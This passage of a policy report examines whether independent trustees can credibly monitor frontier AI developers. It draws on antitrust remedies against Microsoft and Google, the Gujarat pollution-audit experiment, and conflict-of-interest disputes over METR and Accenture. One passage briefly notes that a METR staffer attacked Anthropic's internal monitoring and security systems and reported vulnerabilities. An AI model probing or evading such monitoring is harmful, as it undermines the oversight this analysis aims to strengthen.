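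| FTC settlement | The FTC, through the courts | Financial penalties and a stricter order | No |
| Undertakings to an attorney general, as at OpenAI | The attorney general, through the courts | A court order to comply, or a renewed challenge to the restructuring | No |
| EU merger commitments | The European Commission | Fines or loss of the merger approval | No |
| State law such as SB 53 | The state | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No, but it can revise its framework |

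Publicity can hurt a company that markets itself as careful, but it may fade quickly, and it can't penalize breaches that a contract keeps confidential. The Commission's fines are more reliable. It fined Microsoft for breaking a later commitment to offer Windows users a choice of browser.

Reopening a case is the most severe consequence and probably the least likely. California's memorandum sets no fines, but it makes the attorney general's agreement depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that he was free to challenge the restructuring. But OpenAI's lawyers would know that a judge might hesitate to unwind it years later, because doing so would harm investors and employees who had done nothing wrong.

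For a developer in a close race, a delayed release could cost far more than a $1 million fine. None of the arrangements in the table would automatically delay a release when a trustee reported a problem. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but its members are OpenAI's own directors. A settlement that held back a model until the trustee had confirmed that the promised tests were done would give the company a strong reason to cooperate. Merging companies have a similar incentive because they cannot close their deal until the trustee is in place.

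### The case for voluntary arrangements

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. Anthropic announced METR's new access about two weeks after signing the White House Accord. Regulators have taken longer. Delaware's review of OpenAI took more than a year, and the European Commission set up a monitoring mechanism for Microsoft 16 months after its 2004 decision, then lost in court two years later.

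A willing company can also give a trustee more access than an authority may be able to compel. The Commission had no power to give Microsoft's trustee direct access to source code, but Microsoft could have granted it by contract. Much of the relevant expertise is also in the private sector. Khan observes that the government lacks the model access, methods and talent it would need to evaluate frontier models alone. Even Gallagher, who wants binding standards, thinks there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead at first, since they understood their systems best and regulation could not keep up. Companies and evaluators can try a method of checking and drop it if it fails, while a legislature may take years to correct a bad test written into law.

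The objection is that a company can withdraw its consent, and it has most reason to do so when a promise becomes hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the policy created great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Kaplan's argument is serious, and a trustee at Anthropic alone would not have answered it. The trustee could only have reported the change in policy.

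A better contract could make it harder for a company to remove its evaluator. It could run for a fixed term, allow termination only for good cause and let the evaluator announce publicly that its access had ended. An evaluator shut out in breach of the contract could sue, although a court might award it money instead of ordering the company to restore access. Stopping the company from changing or dropping its commitment is a separate problem, which requires someone with the power to refuse changes, as the Commission can in a merger case.

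OpenAI accepts in its June proposal that the world needs more than voluntary commitments. Voluntary arrangements are still useful to an authority because they show which kinds of access are practical. An attorney general settling with a developer could require it to give a trustee the same access that METR already has at Anthropic, and require court approval for any later change to the developer's promises or the trustee's access.

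## Can a trustee be independent of the company that pays it?

An authority that relies on a trustee learns about the company mostly from the trustee's reports, yet the company proposes the trustee and pays its fees. The best evidence on this kind of arrangement comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often passed plants that broke the pollution limits. When the researchers stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors, and had other people repeat some of the measurements, most of the false reports disappeared. AI evaluators have many of the same ties to the companies they examine, and some of the obvious remedies are hard to apply because so few people can do the work.

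### How a report can lean without anyone lying

Four ties can bias a trustee's report: the company chooses the trustee, the company pays it, the trustee hopes for more work, and the two share staff and friends.

A company that picks its own monitoring trustee can get a lenient report even if the trustee is honest. Experts differ in how they read ambiguous evidence, and a company that knows the candidates' earlier work will tend to propose those who gave other companies the benefit of the doubt. The European Commission's power to reject candidates is only a partial safeguard.

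How much a trustee is paid affects how thoroughly it checks. A trustee with money for only ten tests may truthfully report finding no problems, even though an eleventh test would have exposed one. Companies also have a reason to dispute the trustee's bills, as Apple did with those of a court-appointed monitor.

A checker that hopes for more work has a reason to be easy to deal with. A merging company may need a trustee only once, but its law firm will handle other mergers and can suggest names to each client. Since only a handful of people and firms do this work in the EU, a trustee with a reputation for being difficult could lose much of its business without learning why. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid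 by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Shared staff and friendships influence whose explanations a checker believes. An evaluator who asks the company about a strange test result may accept an answer from a former colleague that they would have questioned further if it came from a stranger. Work by Bazerman and colleagues suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A checker's gradual drift towards the interests of the company it checks is called capture.

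### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they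 reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
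- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

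Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspicious. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Under the old system, auditors understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the new system reduced that understatement by 50% to 70%.

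Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, they found that the same auditors reported more truthfully under the new one, where they had less to gain from pleasing the plant. The result therefore did not come from the new system attracting more honest people.

Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, according to an independent survey about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure and disconnection from the electricity supply, for plants far above the limit.

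The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay achieves little if a plant can secretly pay its auditor more and nobody repeats the measurements. Back-checks are weak if auditors can still win contracts by being known as lenient, and random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

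### What carries over to a single expert trustee

Auditors in the old Gujarat system reported to a public regulator, an arrangement often cited as the main strength of the trustee model, but their reports were still unreliable. The regulator distrusted them so much that its reviews were mostly a formality. The European Commission supervises its trustees much more closely, which probably helps, but they still work without random assignment, central payment or routine back-checks.

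Random assignment requires roughly interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same standard task. An authority seeking an auditor for safety work at a frontier AI developer might find three or four candidates with different specialities, and one drawn at random could lack the relevant expertise.

Back-checks need a measurement that a second person can repeat. The engineering colleges tested for the same pollutants at the same points with the same technology. A trustee could have someone confirm that a safety committee met before a model's release, or rerun some of the model evaluations. It is much harder to repeat a judgement about whether the evaluations were adequate. Paying trustees for the accuracy of such judgements could even do harm, because the authority would have no true reading to compare them with and would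 be rewarding trustees for agreeing with the second reviewer.

A trustee's misconduct would also probably take a different form. Auditors in Gujarat could save money by inventing numbers, whereas an expert with a reputation to protect is more likely to choose whichever of two defensible interpretations favors the company. Statistical analysis can reveal a suspicious cluster of readings just under a limit, but a trustee at one company produces too few findings to reveal such a pattern. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

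### Whom a monitor serves

Even if someone else pays the trustee, it must still work out whose interests to serve. American legal scholars have studied this question for the monitors that prosecutors and regulators place at companies after misconduct. The law professor Veronica Root Martinez examined it in a 2014 article, *The Monitor-"Client" Relationship*. The company pays the monitor but cannot direct the monitor as it would its own lawyer, and the government relies on the monitor's reports without being its employer. Martinez has since argued for making the outcomes of monitorships public, which would let outsiders judge a monitor's work.

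The European mandate is clearer on this point because it puts the Commission in charge. But a monitor often advises the company as well as checking it. If a monitor spends two years helping a company rebuild its compliance programme and then reports that the programme has failed, the monitor is also criticising its own advice.

An AI evaluator could easily become the trustee for a kind of policy it helped to invent. METR, for example, says that it prototyped an approach for matching a developer's safeguards to its models' measured abilities, and that many developers have adopted policies built on the idea. If METR became a trustee for one of those policies, its familiarity with them would make it good at checking compliance, but it might be slow to conclude that the whole approach was not working.

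### The dispute over METR

In the September 2026 announcement, Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators Anthropic would host, and compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators place in banks. SE Gyges argues against METR by citing its lack of authority, as well as friendships, staff numbers, free access to models and the sources of METR's donations.

SE Gyges considers the friendships between METR's staff and AI company employees the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that accountants would normally count as conflicted if they or their managers had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

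METR also had only about 35 employees, few of whom worked directly on model evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands. SE Gyges notes that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units by which these companies charge for the use of their models. The tokens may be worth millions of dollars.

The argument about donors is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the research centre that METR split off from. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient Giving funded that programme. SE Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR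 but admits having no proof.

METR's published policies partly address this problem. METR says it runs on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It acknowledges the free tokens, calls them "significant", and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it cannot remove. It also has many donors with no obvious connection to Anthropic, including The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and a small contract with the European AI Office.

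METR's rule on donations from AI company employees seems to have changed. In a forum post, Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. In the same post she called METR "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave these donations and its free access to models as examples.

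METR does not claim to be an auditor, so some of SE Gyges's criticism applies to Amodei's description of METR rather than to METR itself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" came too early because the science of measuring these risks was so immature.

The suspicion about the RAND grant is the weakest part of the case against METR. The free access matters more, partly for its cash value but mainly because METR needs frontier models for its research and a company can stop providing them. The point about friendships is hard to dismiss because METR's own disclosure supports it. More friendships may well form now that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on equipment that Anthropic supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal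 AI Tools* (2026).

METR has published criticism of Anthropic despite its ties to the company, which counts in favour of its independence. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and in March 2026 reported several new vulnerabilities. But a company might welcome such findings because its engineers can fix the vulnerabilities. A report that Anthropic had broken a promise would be a harder test of METR's independence.

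### Nonprofit evaluators and paid firms

An evaluator can be a nonprofit and still get much of its money from people at AI companies. Transluce is one of the four outside assessors with whom OpenAI announced agreements in November 2026. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and another 6% from that of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. By November 2026, Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations.

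Employees who donate to an evaluator have less control over it than a client who can withhold a fee. Transluce also refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control, and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. But an organisation that gets about a third of its income from one company's staff could expect to lose some of it after publishing a damaging report on that company. Transluce discloses such funding along with its results, so readers of its work on Anthropic can at least see this risk.

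Paid evaluators can argue that donations are a poor basis for a permanent inspection system. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the evaluator Apollo Research says it wants the field to model itself on larger, well-established industries and to pay evaluators fairly. A company's fee also doesn't depend on a foundation's continued interest in AI safety.

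A commercial evaluator such as Accenture, a very large consulting firm, can bring a lot of money to the work but may also have a financial stake in it. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator, to test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. METR could not hire on that scale. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million from six months of fundraising, which is a large sum for a nonprofit.

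But Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year alliance (eWeek, *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership*, 2025). It included a joint business group that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's models, according to ExecutiveBiz. A report that those models were unsafe could therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps its clients use.

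Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it might well meet this standard, but it would have much more trouble meeting the European model mandate's limits on business relationships. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar problem at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. According to the 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

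Stanciuc points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly while saying the money should come from a pool or from governments. Anthropic says it is doing this because neither kind of funding exists yet.

### Remedies when few people are qualified

Barnes says hiring is the main constraint on METR's growth and blames the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. The people who understand frontier models well enough to check them have often worked for a developer, have friends at one, or could get a job there. Rules that exclude everyone with such ties might leave nobody to appoint, so the choice of remedy has to depend partly on how many candidates each would rule out.

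A regulator or attorney general could choose the trustee directly and give the company only a limited right to object, as the FTC does with its monitors. This would not disqualify any candidates, but it would stop the company from proposing people it expects to be lenient. The authority would need technical advice to choose well, and a trustee might still hope for a job at the company afterwards. But an authority already negotiating a settlement could get this change with almost no extra work.

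A pooled levy would also remove the company's control over payment. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose in Tech Policy Press that frontier AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, the largest companies would each have paid about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Their proposal is the closest equivalent to the Gujarat pool, although the researchers in Gujarat raised the money themselves rather than taking it from the plants.

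The proposed rate looks low for evaluators who work inside companies year-round. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range. A voluntary fund would also give its biggest contributors influence, because they could threaten to leave. A mandatory levy would avoid that problem and could fund salaries high enough to attract more evaluators, though training them would take time.

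The evidence for rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie also recommend, is weaker. Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three consecutive years at the same plant, but their reports were still unreliable. Three former chairmen of the American securities regulator testified in favour of mandatory rotation for company auditors around the time of the 2002 reforms, but the final law left it out. At AI companies, a new trustee might need months to learn a developer's systems. If three or four organisations took turns at the same few companies, each would expect to return and so have reason to stay on good terms with them. Replacing individual team members on a staggered schedule would preserve more knowledge and still break up some friendships.

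Cooling-off periods restrict the jobs a trustee can hold before and after the assignment. A long ban covering every developer would make the post unattractive to AI researchers, whose best-paid alternatives are at those companies. A ban covering only the company they checked, like the one in the European model, would restrict them much less. A rule against job talks during the assignment would restrict them less still, and it would address a situation that has already arisen. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports, citing disclosures in METR's own report, that one of the people who worked on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job.

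The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1, which includes a checklist question about employment. The question covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time. It leaves out job offers, recent employment and finished consulting work, so METR could still accurately answer "No". Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

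Conflicts can also make an evaluator too harsh. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in April 2025 and that OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors the following year. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. A trustee's mandate should therefore cover ties to competitors as well as to the company under review.

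Better disclosure would exclude no one, but readers would still have to guess how much a tie had affected a report. American heart associations use a stricter rule that would suit a small field. Experts with ties to a company may discuss a medical guideline that affects its products, but may not vote on the relevant recommendations. Under a similar rule, an AI researcher who had recently left a developer could help a trustee design tests and understand the company's systems, while colleagues without such ties interpreted the results and signed the report.

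Those colleagues would still need someone to check their work. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the four-eyes principle, under which at least two people must approve a decision. If both belong to the same organisation, they probably have the same funders and many of the same friends, so an outside reviewer would be better. The authority could pay a university group or a government institute to repeat a random sample of the trustee's checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The trustee would not know in advance which checks would be repeated. Repeating a fifth of them takes far fewer experts than appointing a second trustee. The authority would also have to look into the reviewer's ties, since the field is small and they can turn up in unexpected places. For example, METR's funders include the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, which would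 otherwise be an obvious choice to review METR's work.

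## How well have trustees worked in European and British technology cases?

The European Commission has twice studied how its remedies turned out in past cases, covering mergers in a 2005 study and other antitrust cases in a 2025 study. Both studies recommend using trustees more widely, but neither could measure how much difference a trustee makes. Microsoft broke a promise for 14 months while the Commission relied largely on the company's own reports, and a trustee would probably have noticed much sooner. A trustee monitored Google for more than three years and reported no breaches, but some of the limits the trustee was preparing to check never took effect.

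### What the 2025 study found

*Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Sciaudone, Neri and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the study of 108 antitrust decisions that Tosini and Whelan summarise. The Commission accepted commitments in 51 of these cases. Of those commitments, 38 concerned only conduct, six were structural and seven mixed the two (Kar, Dewald and Noelanders, 2025, *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies*). Trustees served in most of the mixed cases, more often than in the conduct cases and less often than in the structural ones.

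The researchers then examined twelve important cases in depth, interviewing Commission officials, the companies involved and others in the market. For each remedy, they asked whether the company had carried it out and whether it had achieved what the Commission intended. *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025) lists the verdicts. The twelve cases involved 13 remedies, because the 2004 Microsoft decision contained two, and the researchers reached a firm conclusion on 12 of the remedies.

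| | Fully effective | Partly effective | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company carried out the remedy in full | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company carried it out in part | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Company did not carry it out | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Companies carried out nine of the 12 remedies in full, but only five were fully effective. Remedies that concerned only conduct, as most AI safety commitments do, did worst, with three out of eight fully effective.

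The remaining remedy concerned Broadcom, a chipmaker that had agreed to remove exclusivity terms from its contracts. Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?* (2025) calls what is evidently this case a "black box". There was no monitoring trustee, and the main companies in the market refused to say whether the commitments had made any difference, so the researchers could not verify how far Broadcom had complied. The case also seems to explain why summaries of the study disagree. Tosini and Whelan report that companies fully implemented three quarters of the remedies (nine out of 12). MLex's *Study of EU antitrust remedies highlights shortcomings, calls for bolder approach* (2025) reports that they did not fully implement one third, which is roughly the share if Broadcom counts as a failure.

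The study recommends that the Commission appoint a trustee in every remedy case unless it has compelling reasons not to. It also suggests letting the Commission ask for more than one candidate, make the final choice and replace a trustee quickly if a conflict of interest emerges. For remedies that the Commission imposes, the study proposes changing the law so that the Commission can make the company pay for monitoring, which the 2007 Microsoft judgment prevents.

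Thomas Hoehn, who co-wrote the study, works as a monitoring trustee, so he has a professional interest in this advice. He did not help evaluate Microsoft and Mastercard, two cases in which he had been involved, but the recommendation covers the whole field. *EC study advocates for faster and more efficient EU antitrust remedies* (2025), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, warns of hindsight bias in the study, since the researchers judged old decisions by what people know today.

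A bigger difficulty is that the cases with trustees differed from the others in too many ways to isolate the trustees' effect. Every structural commitment had a trustee, but it is also easier to confirm that a company has sold a business than that it has changed its behaviour. Remedies imposed by the Commission had more and worse problems than those companies offered, and no imposed remedy since 2007 has had a trustee. But a company that has just lost a case may also be less cooperative than one that wrote its own terms. With only twelve cases, chosen for their importance, nobody could separate these explanations. The study therefore gives good reason to want better monitoring, but much weaker evidence that trustees provide it.

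### Late, unsuitable and badly briefed trustees

The older study, *Merger Remedies Study* (Kopke, Kraak and colleagues, 2005), looked more closely at the trustees. Commission staff reviewed 40 merger decisions from 1996 to 2000 and had enough information to judge the monitoring trustee in 36 cases. In half of those, the trustee did not do the job adequately, and some problems went unaddressed as a result.

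Many trustees started too late. In 60% of the sales that had a trustee, the company took more than a month after the Commission's decision to appoint one, and in 18% it took more than two months. Most sellers had six months to find a buyer, so in the slowest cases nobody was checking on them for the first third of that period. Even two weeks could be too long. One trustee who started after two weeks found that the seller had already narrowed the field of buyers. Another started just as quickly, but only because it had worked for the merging companies before and had helped negotiate the remedy on their behalf.

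Other trustees lacked the right skills. Buyers, sellers and some investment banks told the researchers that investment banks were poorly suited to monitoring. One bank assessed the performance of the business for sale using only information from its own colleagues, who were advising the seller. Another admitted that it did not know the industry well enough to detect problems. Trustees could have hired specialists, but the researchers found only three cases in which a trustee passed a very extensive task to a consultant.

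Fees also limited trustees' work. One trustee had agreed to a small flat fee before anyone knew how much monitoring the case would need. It did very little so that its costs would not exceed the fee, and considered itself lucky to make any profit. Cases like this suggest why the Commission's current guidance rules out capped fees.

Mandates were often vague, which allowed some sellers to dispute what the trustee could do. Some mandates were also too narrow. In one case, the trustee knew that the buyer was new to both Europe and the industry, and that the business being sold depended on its main competitor for some of its supplies, but it had no role in reviewing the buyer. The trustee said it could have warned the Commission if it had been more involved. Similarly, if a trustee's mandate at an AI company covered only a list of promised tests, the trustee might learn from staff that an important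 safeguard did not work and have no instruction to tell anyone.

These cases all predate the Commission's first notice on remedies and its model mandate, which dealt with several of the problems. Kopke and colleagues found no case in which trouble with the trustee had, by itself, clearly weakened the business being sold. In all four cases without a trustee, they concluded that having one would have significantly reduced the risk of failure. The poor results therefore support appointing trustees earlier and choosing them better, which could be hard in AI evaluation, where few people are qualified.

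### Microsoft's missing browser screen

In December 2009 Microsoft settled a second European case, about tying its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows. It promised that until 2014 it would show European users a "choice screen" from which they could install a rival browser. According to the European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2013), the screen was very successful at first, and users had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010.

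From May 2011 until July 2012, Microsoft failed to include the browser choice screen in Windows 7 Service Pack 1, and 15 million users in the EU did not see it. The Commission had been relying largely on Microsoft's own reports to monitor compliance, and it opened an investigation in July 2012, when the failure came to light.

Zale (2013), in *European Commission Fines Microsoft for Noncompliance with Browser Choice Commitments*, reports that Microsoft acknowledged the failure, blamed a technical error and said it had improved its software development processes. In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft 561 million euros, its first fine against a company for breaking antitrust commitments. The Commission could have fined it up to 10% of its annual turnover, but gave it credit for cooperating.

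A trustee could have found this fault on a single computer, without access to Microsoft's offices or source code, by installing the update, making Internet Explorer the default browser and checking whether the screen appeared. Rival browser makers could have run the same test, and they were losing downloads, but the failure still lasted 14 months. Evidently, outsiders with a commercial interest cannot be relied on to replace someone whose job is to repeat the check after every update.

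If Microsoft's explanation is true, its reports to the Commission may have been honest but wrong. The same could happen at an AI company. A software update might switch off a filter that the company had promised to maintain, and staff who believed the filter was still working might keep reporting that it was. A trustee would be useful in that case even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone.

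### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Britain's CMA used a trustee in its case on Google's Chrome browser. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which let advertising companies track people from one website to another, and replace them with its own tools, the Privacy Sandbox. The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021 because it feared that rival advertising businesses would lose data they needed while Google kept its own. In its final decision, the CMA (2025) recalls that these businesses knew much less than Google about how the tools were being designed and had little confidence in what Google told them about its intentions.

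In February 2022 the CMA accepted Google's commitments to consult others on the design of the tools, not to favour its own advertising business, and to limit how that business used people's data once the cookies were gone. Google's *An update on our Privacy Sandbox commitments* says the company's revised offer added a monitoring trustee with "the access and technical expertise needed to ensure compliance".

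#### Who checked what

Google appointed the Dutch bank ING as trustee, and the CMA approved the choice in March 2022. Unlike many of the banks in the 2005 study, ING has a specialist trustee department, but it still needed someone who understood the software. The CMA's official case page, *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, records that ING brought in S-RM, a risk consulting firm, as its technical expert six months later. S-RM would help ING follow the flow of data inside Google and understand how the changes to Chrome might affect advertising markets. ING had already submitted its initial report in May and had found nothing of concern to tell the CMA. It is hard to know how much weight to give that report, because it covered data use and ING submitted it four months before it had a technical expert.

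ING and S-RM monitored only the limits on data use, the ban on favouring Google's own business, and a clause that stopped Google from getting round either. The CMA's own staff dealt with the design of the tools, working with the British privacy regulator and taking comments from the industry. This division was sensible because the firms could check Google's internal arrangements closely, while the CMA kept the more contentious question of whether the tools would harm competition.

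Much of the monitoring concerned internal controls. In January 2023, the CMA (2023) described S-RM as applying its technical knowledge to logs and other monitoring records. Work was also under way on controls over contact between the internal groups designing the Privacy Sandbox. By that autumn, the CMA was working with both firms to analyse Google's internal systems, especially who could access which data and where the data went, according to its *Q3 2023 update report* (2023).

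The restrictions on data use would apply only once Google removed the cookies, but the CMA wanted to be sure beforehand that Google would be able to comply. A trustee at an AI company could likewise check in advance whether stronger security controls exist and work. Many safety frameworks commit developers to stronger security once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and a developer that starts building it only then will be late.

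#### A clean record and an abandoned plan

According to the CMA's published updates, ING never reported a breach. In its report on mid-2024, the CMA (2024) noted that the trustee had not reported any non-compliance with the paragraphs it oversaw. The CMA repeated this in its update for the last quarter of that year.

Google may well have complied throughout. It had agreed to the commitments, knew that ING and S-RM were examining its systems, and could correct any weaknesses they pointed out before these led to a breach. But a trustee that missed violations would have produced the same record. Nobody appears to have repeated a sample of ING's checks, as the engineering colleges did with the pollution audits in Gujarat, so there is no way to estimate how many violations ING would have caught.

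Meanwhile, the CMA still had doubts about the project itself. IAPP's *UK CMA issues 2024 first quarter report on Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2024) reports that Google had met all its commitments but needed to make further progress on the CMA's competition concerns before removing the cookies. The CMA also concluded from other companies' tests that publishers using the new tools in place of cookies would earn materially less from advertising. This was probably the most important finding about the Privacy Sandbox during the period, and it did not come from the trustee, whose task was to check Google's conduct.

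In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove the cookies and said it would ask users to choose instead. The CMA thought this also raised competition concerns and began to discuss new commitments. In April 2025 Google abandoned the user choice too, and a few weeks later it asked the CMA to release it from its existing commitments. All fifteen organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation opposed the release. The CMA released Google anyway on 17 October 2025, because the conduct it had worried about was no longer going to happen. Google announced the same day that it was retiring many of the tools.

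The limits on data use therefore never applied, despite the preparation. The trustee was not at fault, and the CMA says the commitments served their purpose by giving others a say while Google was still planning to remove the cookies. Critics were more worried about the future. One publisher suggested that the CMA set thresholds that would bring the commitments back, but the CMA replied that it had no legal means of doing so and would have to open a new investigation.

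AI companies also change their plans often. A developer might promise special safeguards for a risky project, cancel the project, get released from the promise, and then revive the project a year later under another name. An authority negotiating a settlement could guard against this by suspending the promise when the project stops, so that it applies again if the project restarts. The trustee could stop work in the meantime.

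### Google's search offer

The trustee became a point of dispute in an earlier European case against Google. The Commission was concerned that Google favoured its own specialised services, such as shopping comparison, in its search results. Google made several settlement offers in 2013 and 2014. Under the last, Google would have displayed three rivals' services whenever it promoted its own, and a monitoring trustee would have helped the Commission oversee the arrangement.

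Most of the argument was about whether this display would help the rivals, but opponents also objected that Google would propose the candidates for trustee. This was the Commission's normal procedure, and it could reject any candidate. The CMA later accepted much the same procedure for the Privacy Sandbox.

The objection had more force in the search case than in a typical factory sale. It is usually clear whether a buyer has taken over a factory, but people could disagree about whether Google was displaying a rival prominently enough, and a company could hope to find a trustee who would agree with it. Rivals also had to trust the trustee if they were going to bring it complaints. An AI company's critics would probably raise the same objection to a trustee from the company's own shortlist, however good the candidates were.

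No trustee ever took up the post, because the Commission rejected the offer late in 2014. It fined Google 2.42 billion euros in 2017. The episode doesn't show whether a trustee of Google's choosing would have been lenient, but the method of selection reduced support for the settlement somewhat. The Commission could have removed this objection by drawing up the shortlist itself, without changing anything else in the deal.

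### Kept promises that did not work

A trustee's findings can have serious consequences when they concern a clear duty. Neil Barrett, the trustee in the first Microsoft case, found that the technical documents Microsoft had prepared for rivals were inadequate, and in 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft 280.5 million euros for not supplying complete and accurate information. Barrett could compare the documents with what a programmer would need to build a compatible product. Even so, the information took years to become usable, and the 2025 study rates the remedy as only partly carried out and partly effective.

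The other half of the same decision, which required Microsoft to offer Windows without its media player, had the opposite result. The study rates this remedy as fully carried out but not effective at all. Microsoft could still sell the version with the player, and customers had little reason to choose the one without it. A trustee would have been right to report full compliance, but that report would not have shown the Commission whether competition had improved.

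Three more remedies in the study were fully carried out but only partly effective. One capped the royalties of Rambus, which licenses patents on computer memory. The Commission had been concerned that Rambus had misled a standards body into adopting technology covered by its patents. By the time the cap took effect, the market had already adapted to the higher rates, and prices fell less than expected. Better monitoring could not have fixed this, because the remedy came too late.

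An AI developer could likewise run every promised test on schedule and keep complete records while its models learned to do dangerous things that none of the tests covered. A trustee is well placed to notice this, but probably won't report it if its mandate is only to check whether the company ran the tests. Kopke and colleagues recommended that the Commission meet each new trustee at the start to explain the purpose of the remedy, so that the trustee would know what mattered most. An authority dealing with an AI company could do the same, and could also require the trustee to report any promise that the company was keeping but that did not serve its purpose. The authority would also need the power to reopen the terms, because the company would not have broken any of them.

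## How well have monitors worked at American technology companies?

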